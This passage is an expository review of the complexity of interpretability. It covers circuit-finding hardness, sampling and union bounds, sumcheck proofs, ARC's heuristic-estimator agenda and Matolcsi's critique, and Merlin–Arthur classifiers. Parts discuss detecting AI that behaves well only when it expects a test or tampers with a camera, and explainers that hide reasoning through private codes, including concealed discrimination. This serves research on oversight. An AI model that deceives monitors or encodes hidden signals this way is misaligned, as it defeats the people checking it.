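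The proof for local sufficient circuits turns CLIQUE into a network. For example, the question might be whether a group contains three people who all know each other. The network has an input neuron, one neuron per person, one neuron per pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. A pair neuron is active only if the neurons for both people are active, and the output neuron is active only if at least three pair neurons are active. A circuit of eight neurons that still outputs 1 must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and three pair neurons, which leaves room for only three person neurons. Three people can form three pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other. So a fast algorithm for finding small circuits would also find cliques.

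This network has four layers however large the group is, so restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty. Asking only for small circuits doesn't remove it either. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 1,000, and a better algorithm would have to avoid the rapid growth in this number as networks get larger. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) · n^c, where c is a constant. The running time may grow very fast with the parameter k, such as the size of the circuit, but only polynomially with the size n of the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for finding sufficient circuits, even if the depth, the weights and the requested circuit are all small, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which most theorists expect they are not.

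Limiting some parameters does help. Robustness is tractable when the chosen set is small, because 20 neurons have only about a million subsets to test. Limiting the total number of neurons also works, but only because one can then try every possibility.

Accepting a circuit slightly larger than necessary doesn't make the search much easier either. If a polynomial-time method could get within any desired percentage of the smallest sufficient circuit's size, P would equal NP. That theorem doesn't exclude a method that guarantees, say, at most twice the minimum size. For necessary sets, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time methods that guarantee a result within any constant factor of the minimum.

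The difference between minimal and quasi-minimal circuits matters in practice because deleting neurons one at a time can stop before reaching a minimal circuit. Suppose a network's output is 1 + 5 − 5, with one neuron supplying each number. Removing only the 5 or only the −5 changes the output, but removing both leaves it at 1. A search that tests only single deletions therefore keeps all three neurons. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit when its size is unrestricted.

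A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find. Deleting neurons one at a time, in any order, takes the network from working to failing, so at least one deletion must turn a working circuit into a broken one. Binary search over the number of deletions finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit just before that deletion works, but it fails without the next neuron. This is a weak guarantee, since in a circuit of 999 neurons the other 998 may be useless. If the circuit had to work on all inputs, each of the ten tests would itself be a coNP question.

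Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also deletes one component at a time and runs in polynomial time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. They think this explains why its circuits often contain superfluous parts and sometimes fail outside the dataset. The explanation for the superfluous parts is convincing. The failures seem to need less theory to explain, because a circuit tested only on a dataset can fail elsewhere even if a better one would have been easy to find.

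These are all worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier cases than networks built to encode cliques. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. They also warn against inferring hardness from the number of possible circuits, because quasi-minimal circuits are easier to find in an equally large space. Redundancy might make trained networks easier to search by providing more circuits to find, but those circuits would be competing explanations of the same behaviour, as in Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR network.

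One can translate the local NP-complete problems into satisfiability problems and give them to existing solvers, which often do well in practice despite the bad worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that global sufficiency doesn't allow this translation. Algorithms that look for minimal circuits with a formal verifier have to handle the "for all" condition each time they call the verifier.

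### Explanations in terms of inputs

Theorists had earlier studied another kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that guarantees a single prediction whatever the other inputs are. For a loan application, the income and existing debt might be enough to guarantee the decision. As Adolfi and colleagues recount, Barceló and colleagues analysed sufficient reasons for multilayer perceptrons in 2020, and Bassan and colleagues compared local and global versions in 2024. Adolfi and colleagues tightened these results by proving that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

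A sufficient reason explains a single prediction, but it makes a claim about every input that shares the stated feature values. In the XOR model, suppose v1 is 1 and someone claims that this alone guarantees an output of 1. The claim is true exactly when F is unsatisfiable, so an explanation can be hard to check even when it is about one case.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when an input can be removed without changing any of a system's decisions. If a compact program computes the decisions, checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete, even with only two possible actions. The removal fails if two states that differ only in that input require different decisions, so one such pair is a short refutation.

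Choosing which inputs to keep can be harder still, depending on which combinations of inputs can occur. If every combination can occur, exactly one smallest set preserves the decisions, and it consists of the inputs that can change a decision on their own. If some combinations are missing, there may be several such sets, and deciding whether one exists within a given size limit is Σ2-complete. In the network with two equal bits, for example, either bit is enough on the dataset, but only x1 is enough once mixed inputs are allowed.

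Simas also gives a practical example, a classifier of handwritten digits that reads images of sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out images, eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction. On all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images, fifteen were necessary. For each of the four additional blocks, a pair of images proves that it matters. Most of the possible images would never occur as handwriting, so whether eleven or fifteen is the better answer depends on what people will feed into the classifier.

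Simas could establish the second number without checking all 4.3 billion images because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of allowed values and gives one prediction, so Simas only has to compare the boxes. If two boxes with different predictions overlap on every block Simas plans to keep, the plan fails. Structure like this can make a coNP-complete problem easy in a particular case, but someone has to find it or build it in, and neural networks don't usually come with such a list of boxes.

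### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

Hardness results depend on the conjectures they assume, and one well-known conjecture was refuted in October 2026. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula in a certain simple form is satisfiable. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI published an asymptotically faster algorithm, along with a Lean proof. The algorithm's exponent is of order n · log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, also with a Lean proof.

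None of the completeness results above depends on ETH. The reductions hold however fast 3-SAT can be solved, and NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time. It also doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT often adds too many variables.

Adolfi and colleagues name two conjectures behind their intractability results, that P differs from NP and that FPT differs from W[1]. ETH implied both, so there is now one less argument for them, but neither has been refuted. It is less clear which conjectures their theorem against probabilistic approximation depends on, because its proof is a sketch that appeals to "several strongly-believed or established" conjectures without naming them.

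A more precise kind of statement has lost its support. Under ETH, no algorithm could find cliques of size k in time f(k) · n^o(k). Since the circuit in the reduction has roughly k²/2 neurons, this would have implied that finding circuits of size s takes time that grows at least like n to a multiple of √s. That may still be true, since the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, as Computational Complexity notes.

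The algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### What sampling buys

Most researchers don't need a circuit to be right on every input. If they accept one that is right on 99% of inputs from some source, random testing avoids the coNP problem.

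If an explanation is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that it passes N independent random tests is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). For ε = 0.01, 300 tests bring this bound below 5%, so a checker who rejects any explanation that fails a test has at least a 95% chance of catching one that is wrong on 1% of inputs.

This calculation assumes that someone fixed the candidate before drawing the samples. A search that can choose among K candidates may find one that happens to pass. The union bound covers this case. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any bad candidate passes is at most K · e^(−εN). Setting this to δ, the accepted risk of error, gives

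N = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε

| Candidates the search may choose from | Samples needed (ε = 1%, δ = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 5 | 461 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,682 |
| 2¹⁴⁴, every subset of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small | 10,281 |

The bound holds however the search picks its candidate, so it gives soundness against an adversarial search. The search may be low-effort, optimise against the score or be deceptive. It may even use the samples to pick its candidate, provided that the list of possible candidates was fixed before the samples were drawn. The number of possible circuits doubles with each additional component, but the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of that number, and so only in proportion to the number of components. A circuit made of individual connections needs more samples. With 30,000 connections to choose from, the formula gives about 2.1 million.

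The number of attempts matters even when the checker draws fresh samples for every candidate. If a search submits a million bad explanations, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and the checker tests each on 300 new inputs, about 49,000 will pass.

The guarantee also requires perfect agreement on the samples, which few published circuits achieve. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 740 samples are enough to estimate one candidate circuit's rate of agreement with the model to within five percentage points, again with 95% confidence, and about 3,500 are enough for a million candidates. Faithfulness scores that are ratios, and can go below 0 or above 1, need a different calculation. So do alignment maps with continuous parameters, because K is then infinite and one has to measure the flexibility of the search another way.

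Sampling works poorly for rare errors. An explanation that is wrong on one input in a million takes about three million samples to catch, and the 40-bit password takes about 3.3 trillion. This matters most when the rare inputs are the ones people worry about, such as a planted trigger. The samples must also come from the inputs the claim covers.

### Interactive proofs

True claims in coNP may have no short written proof, but a verifier who can ask questions can still become convinced of them. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited power and chooses some of the messages at random. Because of this randomness, completeness and soundness only have to hold with high probability. IP is the class of problems with such proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. IP equals PSPACE,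 as *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) mentions. PSPACE contains NP, coNP and Σ2, so a prover could in principle convince a verifier that a circuit is right on all inputs, or even that no smaller circuit is.

The XOR model can illustrate the method behind this, the sumcheck protocol. The explanation is true if the number of inputs with F = 1 is zero. Let F be "v2 and v3", which is 1 for one of the four inputs, so the explanation is false. A dishonest prover claims that the count is 0.

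1. The parties rewrite F as a polynomial, here v2 · v3, so that they can evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime, say 101.
2. The verifier asks for the sum over v3 as a polynomial in v2. The honest answer is X, because X · 0 + X · 1 = X. But its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts the claimed count. The prover has to lie again, and sends the polynomial 0.
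3. The verifier picks a random number for v2, say 37. The prover now has to defend the claim that 37 · v3, summed over v3 = 0 and v3 = 1, is 0. It sends the polynomial 0 for this too, although the honest answer is 37Y.
4. The verifier picks a random number for v3, say 58, and computes F itself. The result is 37 · 58 = 2,146, which is 25 modulo 101. The prover's polynomial gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

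Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so each random number lets a dishonest prover escape detection with a probability of at most 1/101. A larger prime makes this probability negligible. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds and one evaluation of F, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

The verifier has to keep the random numbers private until the prover has answered. If the prover had known that the verifier would pick 37, it could have sent 41 + 19X in step 2. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 41 and 60, which add up to 101, or 0 in this arithmetic. At 37 it equals 744, which leaves 37 after division by 101. That is the honest value, so the prover could have told the truth from then on and got the false claim accepted.

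An honest prover must add up F over all assignments of the remaining variables, which in general takes exponential time. OpenAI's algorithm could serve as a prover because it counts satisfying assignments, but at any realistic size it would be doing an exhaustive search. Real networks require more work, because someone must first translate their activation functions and rounding into polynomials.

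The verifier needs the weights as well. Fortnow notes that the proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, meaning that it can fail if both parties consult a black box. Suppose the verifier can only run the model on inputs of its choice, and an honest prover can convince it that a circuit is always right. Changing the model's output on a single input, chosen at random from an enormous number, makes that claim false. But the verifier will almost certainly never try that input, so a dishonest prover can get the false claim accepted by sending the same messages as before.

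Learned prover–verifier games use this set-up with trained networks, but the proof of soundness doesn't apply to them. The theorem applies only to formally stated claims, and verifying that a claim is true doesn't show that it was the right claim to make.

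## The argument for training explanations alongside the model

The hardness theorems concern the worst case. An optimiser finds a trained network's weights one small step at a time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, hopes that a second optimiser can build an explanation during the same process, with a similar amount of compute.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts by separating the search for explanations from their evaluation. Once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores explanations, finding them is an ordinary search problem. Researchers can then try gradient descent, the same method used to train the networks. ARC is willing to accept explanations as large and unreadable as the network, as long as another program can use them, and expects these to be easier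 to find than explanations a person can follow.

This is probably the best argument yet for separating search from evaluation, because it would turn the search into a matter of computing power. It depends on finding the right definition and on a guess about how much computing power the search needs.

### Heuristic arguments

Requiring proofs is too demanding, since even a true claim about all of a network's inputs may have no short proof. ARC wants to use heuristic arguments instead, which give a best guess that later arguments can revise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds them from valid deductions plus a default rule that treats two events as independent, and multiplies their probabilities, until someone points out a connection between them.

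The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so if x and x + 2 are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,240. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for this and similar connections multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, to about 6,920. Primes are also denser among smaller numbers, and allowing for this gives about 8,250. The actual count is 8,169.

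A revision can also overturn the estimate. The default rule predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each pair must be even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Without a proof, nobody can rule out a similar revision for twin primes.

A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π, and always returns a number, G(X | π), even if the set is empty. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

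They left off the list the attractive property that each additional valid argument improves the estimate, because they expect no estimator to have it. Suppose one mechanism raises a network's average output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. The default estimate is right by luck, and pointing out only one of the mechanisms makes it wrong by 5. An adversarial search could therefore bias the estimate with a one-sided selection of valid arguments, unless someone else searches for the missing ones, as in Redwood Research's proposal.

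### What the search might cost

ARC's plan assumes that explanations exist. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this the no-coincidence principle, which states that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it to the estimator. The more doubtful conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

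A simple version of the argument is based on parameter counts. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of one of its behaviours needs no more parameters than the model, a random search for the explanation takes no longer than a random search for the model. Real training changes the weights in small steps rather than searching at random, so the claim has to hold at every step. Given a good explanation of the current network, the next change to the explanation should be no larger than the next change to the weights. ARC thinks that if this works for a simple local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

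*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2025) gives a more formal version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into a network's weights. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. An estimator uses the weights and π to estimate the network's average output, and it should be as accurate as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. Because π could simply contain the average, ARC requires the same π to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

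The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it may never extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose π implies an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of 2ⁿ. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ until someone supplies an argument that covers the other inputs.

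E gets the seed because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concedes that standard analysis would be hopeless for a network scrambled this way. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training adds it. Having to watch training could be a serious practical limitation, because companies often build new models on top of old ones, whose training ARC had no chance to watch.

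### Gliders

An explanation is sometimes longer than the system it explains, and counting parameters then no longer helps. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining some regularity might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells.

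Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through a simple case. Two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of timesteps, but in the example this happens on 0.01%. The cause is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

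Scientists who know nothing about gliders train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. A heuristic argument that treats all cells as independent predicts no connection between the sensors. A better argument includes the 0.004% chance that a given spot starts out as a glider, which will probably meet nothing on its way and set off the two sensors 100 steps apart. This raises the estimate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is still too low but much closer.

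A search can find this argument by filling grids at random and checking what appears. A glider has a 0.004% chance of appearing at each cell, so a 158-by-158 grid contains about one on average. More generally, a pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it arises often, so a search that uses about as much computation as the model should find it. This is why the conjecture includes the computation needed to run the model as well as to find it.

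Gliders are a favourable example for search because they arise by chance and are easy to test once found. The example gives less reason to expect that a search could find structure that training built up over many steps, and for that structure ARC has to rely on the stepwise argument. When ARC published the conjecture, it had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case.

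ARC also wants to use explanations to decide whether a glider caused a particular pair of sensor readings. This stands in for a more serious question, whether a camera shows a safe person because the person is safe or because an AI has tampered with the camera. ARC plans to look for any argument that explains nearly all of the correlation in the training data but doesn't cover the new case, and to flag the case if one exists. A strong search can cause false rejections. It can find a detail of the new case that was rare in training and restrict the argument to cases without that detail, which makes every new case look suspicious.

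### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the agenda. In 2025 he described the agenda's problems in three posts, which ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words occur together in its training data. The deeper reasons are in American history, so an explanation of the network has to take the regularity as given. But if the search can take anything as given, it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to. It would then fail to detect a model that behaves well only because it expects a test. ARC had accepted that some weights might have no deeper explanation, and *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* gives the relative value of a queen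 and a pawn in chess as a possible example.

At the time, ARC planned to avoid drawing a sharp line by giving the search a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining the most important things. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A score that rewards deep explanations would encourage the search to rediscover Newton's theory. This could take far more computation than training the model did, and the search might run out of budget before it reached anything related to deception.

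A defender of the plan answered in the comments that training already handles a similar problem: gradient descent determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives, without anyone specifying the division, and the search for explanations could copy these choices. A sceptic replied that training only has to improve the network's predictions. The sceptic added that the search would have to explain a model's scheming reliably, even when the scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on other irrelevant things. I think this is a sound objection to the 2025 plan, since copying the training objective gives no special priority to deception.

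Matolcsi also doubted the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture is a simple statement about grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it.

### The 2026 reply

A 2026 reply, almost certainly by Paul Christiano, dropped much of the position that Matolcsi had criticised. The writer mentions being back at ARC, and Christiano announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Both texts also separate learning about data from "testing computational machinery", and Christiano's comments on his announcement use the reply's example of predicting chess results without playing the games.

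According to the reply, ARC no longer treats any fact about a purely computational system as inexplicable. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the players' algorithms, so an estimator should be able to work out how much losing one hurts a given player. ARC now allows for inexplicable facts only where data comes from an unknown source, such as human writing.

The reply also replaces the single estimator with a family, G_m(X | π), where m is the computing budget. If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a network with random weights, π can be empty. For a network with a trillion trained parameters, ARC hopes that one π of about the same size will help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself.

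Training explanations alongside the model removes the need to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. Training produces a single explanation, π, for all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator handles the endless unstructured details by using more computation when a question requires it. Christiano acknowledged that this makes the agenda look more ambitious.

The data still raises a budget question, as noted in the reply, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to take as given. Christiano would prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning algorithm wouldn't adopt it as a basic fact. This answers Matolcsi's worry about deception well, but it's less clear that it resolves the gravity example, because a preference for simple facts might also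 reward the search for finding one law behind two observations.

The original argument also assumed a verifier for explanations, but the newer plan in *Competing with sampling* doesn't require the estimator to verify π. One reason ARC gives is that the guarantee would already cover the average result of running T and E together. The other is that some true claims are hard to verify, such as the claim that training tried many sets of weights and kept one with an unusually high average output. E can observe this during training, but the estimator has to rely on E's report without verifying it.

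Verification would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of parameters, which ARC considers too slow. The reason resembles the union bound for circuits. Without verification, the guarantee holds for an adversarially chosen network but not for an adversarial explainer. ARC would have to trust E, so this version loses the soundness that made untrusted search attractive.

Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Matolcsi had put the chance of the ambitious agenda working at about zero.

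### Random networks

ARC's clearest technical result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the weights of a particular multilayer perceptron to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running it on any input.

The method tracks cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution. The lowest orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and approximates the cumulants of each layer in turn. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The heuristic step is to ignore cumulants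 above some order K.

For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε.

The researchers tested the algorithms on networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that the researchers haven't optimised.

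The method did especially well on rare events, where sampling is weakest. The researchers used it to estimate how often an output exceeds a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. The typical error was below 30% for events expected only once in about 570,000 samples, 100 times as many. If this worked for trained models, it could help with behaviours too rare to show up in testing.

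But random networks contain no learned structure, so π is empty. The result supports the idea of a mechanistic estimator but does not test the conjecture about finding explanations. In a small training experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

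ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no full solution. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which the estimator needs advice about structure. In the comments on his return, Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that success on its AlgZoo collection of small models would be a huge milestone. Matolcsi had named a similar test in 2025, saying he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

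## Experiments that train an explainer against a checker

Outside ARC, researchers have trained explainers since at least 2016, mostly for a simpler kind of explanation, which identifies the part of an input that determines a classifier's answer. In the usual design, one network (the selector) picks a few words or pixels from the input, and a second network (the classifier) predicts the label from those alone. The selector searches for explanations and the classifier checks them, because a selection counts as good if it leads to the right label. Researchers train both networks for accuracy, which is a mistake because the two can reach high accuracy through a private code, where the selector's choice of words or pixels signals the label to the classifier.

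### Private codes

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset with 100 pictures of boats and 100 of islands, all containing both sea and sky. The selector receives the whole picture and shows the classifier a patch of sea if there is a boat and a patch of sky if there is an island. The classifier learns this rule and gets all 200 pictures right. But the explanation "this is a boat because of the sea" is false, since half of the pictures with sea are islands. The selector has already identified the boat, and the patch is only a code for the result. Testing on new pictures doesn't expose the code, because it works equally well on them.

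*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) named this problem degeneration and described an even simpler code, in which the selector shows the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. In another, it shows a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The paper also found degenerate selections in practice. From a review that compared a beer to swamp water, one selector picked a full stop, the word "looks" and "no" twice.

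Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a selector that could show a classifier only one pixel of a handwritten digit. The classifier still identified 96% of the digits, because the pixel's position encoded the digit. They also proved that the best solution to the training objective never selects more than one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises large selections.

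A code can also hide only part of the reasoning. In patients with chest pain, the troponin level, a sign of heart injury, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can read the troponin level and show the classifier only the more informative image. The classifier can then infer what it needs to know about troponin from which image it received, so troponin never appears in the explanation even though it matters for every patient.

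Jethani and colleagues address this by separating the checker from the search. They train a second classifier on random selections that include each feature with a 50% chance, and use it to score the selector's choices. It never trains on those choices, so it can't learn the code. Retraining a classifier on them, as an earlier evaluation method does, would let it learn the code again. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) also recommends separate training, but warns that the explainer can still be unfaithful on inputs unlike its training data.

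Other researchers kept the joint training but tried to constrain it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) lists several attempts, such as giving the two networks different learning rates or making them share an encoder. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) points out that rewarding the selector for choosing features that are highly informative about the label isn't enough, because sufficiently powerful networks can still develop a common code.

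*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* added an opponent that tries to predict the label from whatever the selector leaves out. If the selector shows only a comma, the informative words remain for the opponent, and the selector loses reward. This blocks the simple codes, but Wäldchen and colleagues found a cleverer one that survives. It works on four reviews like these:

| Review | Label | Shown to the classifier | Left for the opponent |
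|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was good | positive | good | The movie was |
| The movie was not good | negative | The, good | movie was not |
| The movie was bad | negative | bad | The movie was |
| The movie was not bad | positive | The, bad | movie was not |

The selector uses "The" as a private sign for "not". The classifier is always right. The opponent can only guess, because each remainder occurs once with each label. Yet every selection also fits one positive and one negative review, so no selection is evidence for the label on its own.

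### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A hostile selector can break this code by showing the classifier only "good" from "The movie was not good", which leads it to answer "positive". *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) introduced such selectors, and Wäldchen and colleagues used them to derive a guarantee. They call the helpful selector Merlin, the hostile one Morgana and the classifier Arthur. Arthur's input doesn't identify which selector sent a feature, and Arthur may answer "Don't know".

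In the boat example, training could go like this:

1. Merlin and Arthur settle on the code, with sea for boats and sky for islands.
2. Morgana shows Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
3. Arthur's training penalises this error, so he starts to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. Merlin's code stops working, and he has to show something that only boats have, such as a hull.

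Completeness and soundness are measured as error rates, each taken from the class where it is highest. The completeness error, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the right label when Merlin picks the feature. The soundness error, ε_s, is how often he gives the wrong label when Morgana picks it. Abstaining counts only as a completeness error, so an Arthur who always abstains has ε_s = 0 but ε_c = 1.

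The guarantee concerns precision. To compute it, take a random picture and the feature Merlin picks from it, and find what fraction of all pictures with that feature have the same label. The average of this fraction is the precision. Sea patches in the example have a precision of 50%, which is no better than chance. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

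B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, while κ and α describe the data and Morgana's skill. Precision is at least 90% if the classes are balanced, both error rates are 5%, and κ/α is 1. An average feature then carries at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. The bound on precision falls to 71% if κ/α is 6, and to 44% if it is 20, which is too low to be useful.

The number κ measures what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. Suppose class A has six pictures, each showing a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. Class B has six pictures, each showing one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is informative. But if Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, he succeeds on twelve of the fourteen pictures, and Morgana can exploit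 this strategy only on the other two. Both error rates are therefore 1 in 7, although precision is 50%. In this example, κ is 6.

The other number, α, compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on pictures that contain one of Merlin's features. α can be tiny if Morgana's task is harder. In one constructed dataset, Merlin shows a set of pixels whose values add up to a certain total. Morgana would have to find such a set among many irrelevant pixels, which is an NP-hard problem. The features for that class are therefore uninformative even though Arthur classifies perfectly and Morgana fails.

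The bound also assumes two classes, inputs that each belong to exactly one of them, and representative test data. For small tables of data, Morgana can try every option, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven features out of 14. For images, α depends on the search method. Wäldchen and colleagues say they can't currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. They conjecture that Merlin would have trouble finding such codes even where they exist. This is plausible, but relying on it weakens the guarantee, because the measured error rates imply nothing unless the conjecture is true.

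### What the classifiers did in practice

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could conceal discrimination. They trained the system on census data to accept only men, with Merlin showing one feature of each person. They then penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex.

| Training | Feature Merlin showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness ignored, penalty 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | discrimination continued, hidden |
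| Soundness of at least 90%, penalty 3.5 | sex | discrimination continued, visible |
| Soundness of at least 90%, penalty 10 | other features | accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks to fool six popular explanation methods. These networks predicted sex with about 98% accuracy, against 75% for a network without access to sex, but the explanations barely highlighted that feature. So the hostile selector prevented a manipulation that worked against these methods. But it can't remove real correlations between sex and other features. The main experiment had left out marital status and family relationship, which strongly indicate a person's sex. When they were included, Merlin avoided showing sex even under the larger penalty, and Arthur still reached 71% accuracy, mostly by using family relationship.

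They also checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where small features recur often enough to measure precision directly. The measured precision always exceeded the bound calculated by assuming moderate κ and α. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes.

The method scaled badly to ordinary photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) plays the game with concepts instead of pixels. A pretrained network scores each image for a long list of concepts, then Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 concepts to show Arthur.

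| Dataset | Version | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | pixels | 15.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | concepts | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | pixels | 35.1% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | concepts | 67.0% | 99.9% |

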